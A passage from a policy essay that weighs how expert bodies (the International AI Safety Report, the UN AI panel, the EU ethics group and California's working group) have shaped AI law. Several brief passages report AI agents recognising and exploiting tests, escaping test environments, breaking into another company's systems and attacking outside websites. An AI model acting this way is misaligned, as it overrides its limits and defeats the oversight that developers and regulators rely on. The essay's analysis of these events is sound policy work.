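Other experiments show the same pattern. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 experiments, most of them on climate change or genetically modified food. A single message about the scientific consensus shifted perceptions of what scientists think by 0.55 standard deviations, but people's own factual beliefs by only 0.12. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven brief climate messages, one of them about scientific consensus, on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and the most effective raised belief by only 2.3 percentage points.

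So people readily accept what they are told about the experts but change their own views only a little. That may be reasonable, since many participants already believed in climate change and their views could not shift much further. In the 27-country test, the message worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists and on the political right, largely because they had underestimated the scientists' agreement by more. It did not increase polarization, which some researchers had feared.

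Telling people how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines led more of them to get vaccinated. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. When 2,101 members of the public were asked to guess that share, the most common answer was 50%. The researchers told a randomly chosen part of this sample the true figure and followed everyone for nine months. Vaccination was about four or five percentage points higher in the informed group, and the difference lasted.

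The Czech message probably had an advantage over climate messages because patients and doctors both want the patient to stay well. A patient who learns what doctors think therefore almost knows what to do. But someone can accept everything scientists say about the climate and still object to paying more for petrol.

AI experts could not honestly send a consensus message about catastrophe like the one on climate change, because they disagree too much about how likely catastrophe is. They might be able to send one about a narrower claim. For example, most respondents to Field's small survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

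### When people dislike the answer

Economists have had little success persuading people against their inclinations. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, 2013) compared the views of leading economists with those of a representative sample of the public and found an average gap of 35 percentage points. The gap was widest on the questions where the economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference. Sapienza and Zingales suspect that the public doubted the assumptions behind the economists' answers. An economist who says a tax would work may be assuming that the government would return the money to taxpayers, and a voter may reasonably expect that it won't.

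People can also avoid unwelcome advice by deciding that the person giving it is not an expert. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed 1,500 American adults profiles of invented scientists, each with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants read a randomly assigned passage in which the scientist described a risk, such as climate change or nuclear waste, as either high or low. The scientist's credentials were the same in both versions, but people were much more likely to call the scientist a trustworthy expert if the passage agreed with their existing outlook.

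This seriously limits how far expert bodies can legitimate decisions. A government most needs experts' help when its decision is unpopular, which is also when opponents have most reason to question the experts' standing. The result is consistent with the 27-country test, in which sceptics did respond to the climate message. That message reported what nearly all scientists think, whereas Kahan and colleagues' participants judged one scientist at a time, and one person is easier to dismiss than a whole profession.

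Research on other ways of making decisions acceptable suggests something similar. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran many experiments, some with imaginary decisions and some with real ones. They found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. These experiments concerned procedures in general, such as whether people had a say, and consulting experts might work differently. If it works similarly, a government can expect an expert panel to soften opposition to an unpopular rule on AI, but not to turn many opponents into supporters.

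## What have the two international AI assessments added?

Since July 2026, governments have had two international expert reports on AI to draw on. The International AI Safety Report, which followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, appeared in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in autumn 2025. The UN's scientific panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026.

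The two assessments share several people. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work behind today's AI, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two of the safety report's senior advisers in 2026 also sit on the UN panel, as does India's nominee to the advisory group listed in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The panel's report also cites the safety report at least seven times. When both reports reach the same conclusion, a minister shouldn't count it as two independent opinions, because it comes partly from the same people.

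### Who controls the text

Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the safety report, and more than 30 writers work under him. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate someone to an advisory panel. These nominees gave "technical feedback only", according to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior researchers, civil society groups, 18 companies and the nominees then comment on a full draft, and the writers adopt the comments they find appropriate. The companies in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

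The report's writers have the last word on its content. No government can block a sentence, whereas delegates at an IPCC approval session can. The UK government wrote that industry and governments had no influence over the content of the 2025 edition, but that can't be literally true, because the same page says the writers included "valuable input" from industry leaders where they saw a need.

The UN panel formally has the same freedom. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members state that they had full discretion over the report's content. Three United Nations University staff members helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on substance. Nine officials from UN bodies such as UNESCO served as rapporteurs.

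Some passages do favour the UN. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists, and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help. The members may sincerely believe all this, but the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and these passages come close to doing so on behalf of the organisation that set it up.

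The members also wrote with some diplomatic caution. Their case study on elections describes faked phone calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" but names neither the person nor the country. Another recounts the death of a 14-year-old boy after intense conversations with a chatbot but does not name the company, although the panel names Anthropic and OpenAI elsewhere. Although no government approved the text line by line, the members may have avoided trouble in advance, as IPCC authors can when they expect delegates to object to a figure.

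| | International AI Safety Report (2026) | UN Preliminary Report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK government chose the chair; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who decides on the text | The chair and the writers | The 40 members |
| Outside review | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups | None described; the panel plans wider consultation |
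| Dissent | Contributors may ask to note it | No individual dissents |
| Time taken | About a year, using evidence from before December 2025 | About three months from the first meeting |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |

### How the reports record disagreement

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had a page headed "Differing views", where Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, objected to the tone. He thought the language might give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. Because the objection appeared with the text, readers could judge for themselves. The body of the report also described disagreements among researchers, which Computer Weekly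 put in its headline, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) says that contributors try to reach consensus and that the report can note dissenting views where differences remain. The contents list of the 2026 edition has no page of differing views, perhaps because nobody asked for one.

The UN panel handled dissent with a disclaimer. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous".

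Some disclaimer of this kind is hard to avoid. If a report contains 100 findings and a member has an independent 99% chance of agreeing with each one, the chance that the member agrees with all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A panel that required all 40 members to endorse everything would have to delete most of what made the report useful. The safety report's similar disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent even the chair's views.

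The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complain that it played down the disagreement (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They quote the panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is a much stronger admission than the panel made. The panel does report disputes among researchers. For example, it cites forecasts of AI's economic effect that range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output.

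The criticism is right about disputes among the members. A government can't tell whether 39 of the 40 accept a finding or only 25 do, though agreement among 39 would justify much more confidence. The panel also doesn't rate its confidence in each finding, whereas IPCC authors do.

### What the reports add to the research

Most of the facts in both reports were already public, but an assessment can add a judgement about what conflicting studies mean together. For example, one study of US workers aged 22 to 25 found that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other jobs, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. An official who read only one of these studies would misjudge the overall evidence.

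Bengio, Clare and colleagues find no sign yet that AI has affected overall employment, but some sign that demand is falling for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. Their conclusion is consistent with both studies. The UN panel takes the difference between the studies' results as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different national institutions. That may be true, but the first study looked at young workers and the second wasn't limited to them, so the difference could be due to age as easily as to country.

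The safety report also shows where general impressions are wrong. Some studies find that programmers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI. In another study, experienced programmers working on complex code were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. In one test, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. That comparison could keep a ministry in Addis Ababa from mistakenly buying a model because of its American scores.

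For the second edition, the writers also went beyond summarising and worked with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The writers call all four scenarios plausible and give none a probability. A government can use the scenarios to check whether a plan would work in different futures, but hardly any outcome in 2030 could prove the scenarios wrong.

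In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting estimated a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Superforecasters estimated an 8% chance.

The lists of evidence gaps may be the most useful original part of both reports. The United Nations panel can't yet say whether gains on single tasks will speed up growth across whole economies, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that they rarely come with any measure of whether they work. The safety report adds that outsiders know very little about the systems AI companies use internally, and that most developers do not track or disclose whether a model's training data included the questions it is tested on.

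These gaps call for different remedies. Economists can study growth with better statistics and more time. Outside researchers can't find out what a company runs on its own servers unless the company discloses it, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Neither list sorts the gaps this way, though doing so would help a government decide where to spend money and where to legislate.

The UN panel's report contains errors that show its haste. In the main text, the panel gives economists' median forecast of AI's contribution to productivity growth as about 1.2% a year by 2030, but in its footnote 1.2% is the growth from all causes. An outside reviewer would probably have caught this error, which matters to any finance ministry that uses the number. In the summary, the panel says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the underlying finding, which appears correctly later in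 the report, covers only the United States and compares 2018 with 1940. The reference list also includes one paper on medical translation three times.

Countries differ in how much they gain from such reports. Britain has its own institute for testing models, whose staff read the original papers. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance, and most governments lack technical staff. A free and fairly reliable summary could be very useful to those governments, even if it contained nothing new to specialists.

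### The evidence dilemma

The safety report named the evidence dilemma, and both groups put it at the centre of their work. According to the report, waiting for evidence is risky, but a government that acts before it has the evidence may entrench measures that don't work or do harm.

A small example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI capability is dangerous. If it is, it will cause harm of 100 unless a safety rule is in place. The rule costs 10 whether the government adopts it now or later. Researchers will establish within a year whether the capability is dangerous, but if it is, there is a 30% chance that the harm happens before they finish.

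Acting now costs 10. If the government waits and the danger is real, it should expect 30 in harm (30% of 100) plus 10 for the rule it then adopts, a total of 40. The danger has only a 20% chance of being real, so waiting costs 8 on average and is the better choice. Acting now would be better if a real danger had more than a 40% chance of causing harm during the year. At 50%, for example, waiting would cost 20% of 60, or 12.

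So the government needs to estimate how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, what drawbacks the rule would have, and how soon the evidence will arrive compared with the harm. The two reports discuss the danger's likelihood and severity at length, at least qualitatively. They contain much less on the drawbacks of acting too soon or on how long particular questions will take to answer.

The UN panel also presents the dilemma more one-sidedly. It credits the idea to the safety report, but its summary mentions only the danger that evidence will come too late, not the danger of locking in a bad rule. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay" because waiting was becoming more harmful (United Nations, 2026). In the example, that would be good advice at 50% but bad advice at 30%.

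The panel is more helpful on how to reduce the problem. It recommends testing models in realistic settings, tracking how systems behave after release, and wider reporting of incidents, all of which would produce evidence sooner. If better tests could settle the question in three months, there would be less time for harm to occur before the answer arrived, and a government that would otherwise have to act at once might be able to wait.

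### Four statements checked against events

The second safety report came out in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025. Several of its statements about capabilities are specific enough to check.

| Statement in February 2026 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | AI reached 88% in the first half of 2026 |
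| If the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027, with 80% reliability | AI reached 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Most experts agree that AI cannot solve mathematics and science problems that need new insight | AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem |
| Current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control | AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems |

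The FrontierMath forecast came from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the 88% figure comes from the UN panel. AI passed the level experts had expected by 2030 about four years early. The safety report deserves little blame for this, since nearly all forecasters made the same mistake about mathematics.

The February forecast for software extended a trend in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, starting from about 30 minutes. Reaching 3.1 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, so on that trend AI should have got there around the middle of 2027. It got there about a year sooner. The UN panel, with newer data, put the doubling time at four to seven months. A single strong model can distort such a short comparison, but a government that relied on the February figures would have expected 2026's systems to arrive in 2027.

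The statement about new insight has held up worst. It was presented as something most experts agreed on, but according to Todd it was out of date by September. A consensus statement about what a technology cannot do is risky when the technology improves this fast, because experts need time to notice that they should change their minds.

The loss-of-control statement is still defensible. The report used "loss of control" to mean that a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and the breach of Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 did not go that far. The report had also said that systems were improving in relevant ways. But an official who read "lack the capabilities" in February would probably have been surprised by what agents did a few months later. The UN panel's wording held up better. The panel wrote that there were no scientific guarantees that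 agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

The first three statements all erred towards slower progress, which resembles the caution that Brysse and colleagues found among climate scientists. As with the IPCC, the analysis of a mechanism was more reliable than the dates. The safety report was right in one of its main warnings, that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so that testers might miss dangerous capabilities. Within months, agents from two leading companies had escaped from test environments.

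### How much rests on developers' own data

The safety report marks sources that come mainly from industry with an asterisk, so readers can count them. In the chapter on current capabilities, 32 of 88 sources have one, including nine of the ten behind the opening paragraph on what AI can do but only eight of the 30 in the part on its limitations. This makes sense, since developers have a strong reason to publish their models' best scores and outsiders have more reason to look for failures. It also means that outsiders have checked the more flattering claims least.

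The UN panel writes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relies on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for developers' influence.

They are partly right. The panel's case study of Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking abilities, relies mostly on Anthropic and on Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which had used the model. The panel repeats that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely trusted operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in common video software. Anyone with the right skills can confirm that such flaws exist, so it matters less that the developer reported them. Relying on the developer matters much more when the claim is that a model is safe, because nobody can inspect a flaw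 that the developer's tests missed.

The complaint is weaker for some of the panel's other evidence. Tucker and colleagues object to the panel's use of the doubling time for software tasks, which they attribute to developers or groups close to developers. The estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests models from several companies. Much of the panel's data on benchmark scores and investment comes from Epoch AI, which is also outside the companies. Both groups depend on developers for access to some models, so they aren't wholly independent, but neither has a product to sell.

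Neither expert body can compel a company to hand anything over. Companies also comment on drafts of the safety report, but a company that could correct a false impression by revealing an unpublished test may choose not to.

### The vote and the American objection

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. AP (2026) called the result overwhelming. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member countries did not vote. The American delegate had asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies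 that would decide economic and strategic competition.

This was an objection to the UN's role. Neither the objection nor the 117 votes in favour can be used to judge the panel's accuracy, because the governments were voting on a list of people and the panel had not yet written anything. If they had approved a finished text that some of them disliked, their approval would have been better evidence of the text's quality.

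The American position matters more for what the panel can achieve. According to the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A shared body of evidence is less useful in negotiations if the country with most of the industry doesn't accept its source. Two American researchers still sit on the panel.

The US government also seems to have stepped back from the safety report. In 2024 it nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce to the advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including every country on the 2024 list except the United States. It gives no reason for the absence. The report probably lost little expertise, since researchers from MIT, Stanford and Princeton still helped to write it and American companies still reviewed it. But the writers can no longer present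 it as something the American government helped to produce.

Some supporters of the UN panel had concerns too. The British delegate said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour, and asked the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Their first report describes how often they met, but not how they settled disputes. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who he said had a senior role at a state-owned bank.

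### From summits to Geneva

The British organisers have timed every main edition of the safety report for a summit. They presented the interim edition in Seoul in 2024 and the first full one in Paris in 2025, and scheduled the second for New Delhi in February 2026. Ministers from the host governments have written forewords. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote that the effort would "build trust, enable adoption" and help AI bring prosperity. Narayan openly gives the report a legitimating function. He expects people to accept AI more readily because experts have examined it, although the experts' main message was that reliable safety testing had become harder.

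In the foreword, India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to India's priorities of fair access to computing power and data, although the writers had just narrowed their subject to risks at the frontier of AI. This looks like a small example of what Boswell calls substantiating use.

The UN designed its panel around a meeting of its own, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel finished its report five days before the meeting and planned to present its findings there, with over 30 of its members due to attend. The timing made the report hard to ignore but left delegates less than a week to study it. The meeting's date probably also explains why the panel took only three months to finish the report.

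UN officials made stronger claims for the report than the panel's members did. At the launch, Guterres described the panel as the first "fully independent scientific body" of its kind (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, said that the realities described in the report were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The members had summarised existing research and verified very little themselves. They called the result preliminary and listed subjects on which they could not draw confident conclusions. A delegate who heard only Gill might have trusted the findings more than the members did.

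### Interests and donors

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain paid for the panel's work, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on the fortune of eBay's founder. The panel names these donors but not the amounts or any conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture, but that the public is being asked to trust that the members are independent. They want itemised declarations, among other changes. Dignum, one of the five critics, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and so wanted it to exist. The website that published their criticism disclosed that it has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

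The lack of declarations is more serious because, by Oweke's count, four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but a few people may draft a specialised passage that the rest have little time to check, and the panel does not say who wrote what. Still, a panel with nobody from industry would know less about its subject, since the panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

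In reply, the panel points out that its members serve in a personal capacity. UN rules cover their conduct, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This deals with orders from an employer, but not with a member who owns shares in a company and needs no instructions to see what would help it. No critic has identified a passage that a donor or employer changed, and the panel's repeated warnings about the power of a few American firms would be odd if those firms had captured it. Declarations of interest would still take little effort, and they would let others check a worry like Ukraine's.

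Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's summary. The UN has answered that question, since the panel's findings need no official approval.

### Frontier risk and the definition of AI

The same critics think that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophe, covers the harms of existing systems less thoroughly, and so mirrors the research interests of its best-known members. The contents only partly support this. Two of the panel's eight main findings are mainly about testing and controlling advanced systems. The others cover industry concentration, unequal access, neglected languages, the conditions under which AI is useful, false information and human rights. Even in the summary, sexual abuse material, deepfakes and damage to mental health appear before catastrophic risk. The critics' impression may come more from the launch, where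 Bengio warned of catastrophic harm and Ressa of risks "to our species".

Their point about method is better. The panel doesn't explain how it chose or ordered its topics. The safety report does explain why its 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, so readers can dispute the choice. It says that the choice followed wide consultation, that its analysis would be most valuable where uncertainty was greatest, and that the UN panel was expected to cover broader concerns.

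Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), objects to the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* and compares it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI Act restored the one about design. The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or who sets them. Salvaggio argues that this makes AI seem to act by itself, and that governments will copy the wording into policy.

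Salvaggio concedes that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". The report contains more such passages than he acknowledges, and someone who read all of it would not conclude that nobody is to blame. The panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that teaching people about AI does not replace developers' responsibility.

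He also argues that warnings about extinction act as free advertising for AI companies. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. The panel's wording also describes one real difficulty, because agents have done things that their developers did not intend and had told them not to do. A developer can still be responsible for such a system, just as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites. Lawmakers who borrowed the panel's definition would have to specify who is responsible for the system, as the EU did by placing duties on the companies that provide and use it.

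## Have expert groups changed AI law and policy?

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report address every government at once, so it is hard to trace a particular law to either. The influence of a group that advises one government or company is easier to trace. Outsiders can compare its advice with what the decision-makers had already planned and what they then decided, to estimate what would have happened without the advice.

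### Red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, counts 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including those from the industry's lobbying associations. Only four members were experts in ethics. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobbying association with a seat, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

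The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. The final guidelines of April 2019 refer to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh up, and contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

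Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation, gave a similar account and particularly blamed the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Both witnesses had lost the argument, so their accounts give only one side. But the texts support them on the main point, and the softening began early. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, already listed such uses as "critical concerns".

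Academics, rather than industry, seem to have been behind another deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as systems becoming so intelligent that they act independently. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Dignum is also one of the critics who think the UN panel emphasises catastrophe too much. The group cut the section to a footnote, saying that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out. Seven years later, the Commission called a special meeting of its new scientific panel to discuss AI models that had escaped control.

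Metzinger called this kind of exercise "ethics washing", in which companies debate ethics to delay or prevent laws. Yet in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though a compromise he was "not proud" of.

### What reached the AI Act

The group's defenders reply that its work shaped the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Four of the guidelines' seven principles have close counterparts among those requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. The Act's preamble also lists all seven but calls them "non-binding", as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital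 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* shows. The Act leaves environmental well-being, for example, mostly to voluntary codes.

The red lines had a stranger history.

| Proposed red line | Ethics guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | A concern | Banned for live police use in public places, with exceptions |
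| AI that hides what it is | A concern | Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |

Three of the four thus returned in some form as binding law. The expert group played a small part. In June 2019 it published policy recommendations proposing 33 actions, according to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI*, including a ban on mass scoring of individuals. But data protection authorities, campaigners and many members of the European Parliament were also demanding bans, and would probably have done so even if the group had never met. Companies had got the red lines removed from an advisory text, but they could not keep them out of a law that elected politicians had to pass.

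The EU would very likely have legislated without the group. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as president of the Commission. The requirements might have been rather different, because officials would not have had a list that companies had already tested. So the group seems to have informed the Act's technical content, but to have had much less effect on whether the EU legislated or what the Act would forbid.

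Some of the expert group's members thought the Commission had used them for show. After the Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020, two philosophers in the group, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had failed to listen to its own experts. In the German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, they asked whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf. Their criticism is compatible with the group's influence on the Act, because the Commission could have adopted the experts' practical requirements while ignoring what the ethicists cared about most.

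### California's experts, between a veto and a law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop better rules: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and Cuéllar had signed the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety.

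Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released its final report on 17 June. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) reported that the group's principles included whistleblower protection and other measures to make companies more open. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

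| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Experts' report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Required | More disclosure recommended | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Reporting system recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation recommended | Not required, but companies must disclose how far they use it |
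| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not among its principles | Not required |
| Duty of care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | Not among its principles | No, but the state can fine companies for breaking their own safety plans |

Most of what the experts recommended had already been in the vetoed bill, and their contribution was mainly to select from it. They looked at how other industries had handled risk and argued for getting more information from companies before imposing heavier duties on them. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the result as principles for "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety with innovation.

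The order of events suggests that this advice changed the law's content. When Wiener drafted SB 53 early in 2025, it covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, both left over from SB 1047. In July, three weeks after the experts' final report, he added the safety plans and incident reports and said he was following their recommendations. SB 1047 had contained the same ideas, but he left them out of the new bill until the governor's own experts endorsed them. If the group had concluded that such rules were premature, Wiener would have had much less reason to add them, and Newsom would have had a good excuse for another veto.

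The report also gave Newsom political cover, because he could present SB 53 as the product of a careful expert process that he had started. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the bill he had criticised for covering only large models. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so in this respect it is even more focused on big companies. The experts had warned against relying on computing power alone, which gives some support to adding a revenue test, but that test doesn't answer Newsom's objection that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

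Lawmakers did not follow the experts on outside checks. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement before the final vote. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside websites, Newsom ordered new proposals, including ones for outside evaluation and a kill switch. The kill switch had been in SB 1047 but not in the experts' principles. The research on outside evaluation had changed much less than the politics, and the incidents prompted action on it when the experts' report had not.

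California would probably have passed a similar law at some point without the group, since Wiener was already working on a new bill and several leading companies were publishing safety plans voluntarily. The group most likely made the law come sooner and steered it towards disclosure. Newsom influenced this result by choosing the group's leaders, although nothing suggests he told them what to write.

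### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

California's experts finished their work when they handed over their report. The scientific panel for the EU's AI Act has a continuing role in enforcement, including a legal right to raise an alarm without being asked. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 members to the panel, the maximum allowed, for renewable two-year terms.

At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The rest can come from elsewhere, as the Swiss, American and Canadian members do. Yoshua Bengio is one of the Canadians.

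The EU panel's conflict rules are stricter than the UN panel's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban does not cover earlier jobs, such as member Miles Brundage's former role leading policy research at OpenAI. It also concerns members' own contracts, but some members come from organisations that deal with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave the panel with few people who have seen how the companies work, and the declarations at least let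 outsiders judge members' interests.

An alarm, which the Act calls a qualified alert, works like this:

1. Members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at the level of the whole EU, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. They can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60, votes to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
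3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. It can begin formal measures, such as demanding documents or testing the model, or it can close the alert.
4. If it begins measures, the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on them.

The panel can do more than advise, because the AI Office can't stop it from sending an alert and must then make a decision, though it doesn't have to act. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can avoid unwelcome advice by not calling a committee. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding text in the European Commission's *Article 90* provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office can also ask for more information, and the two-week period doesn't start until it has a complete alert. It must give reasons when it refuses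 a panel request for company documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

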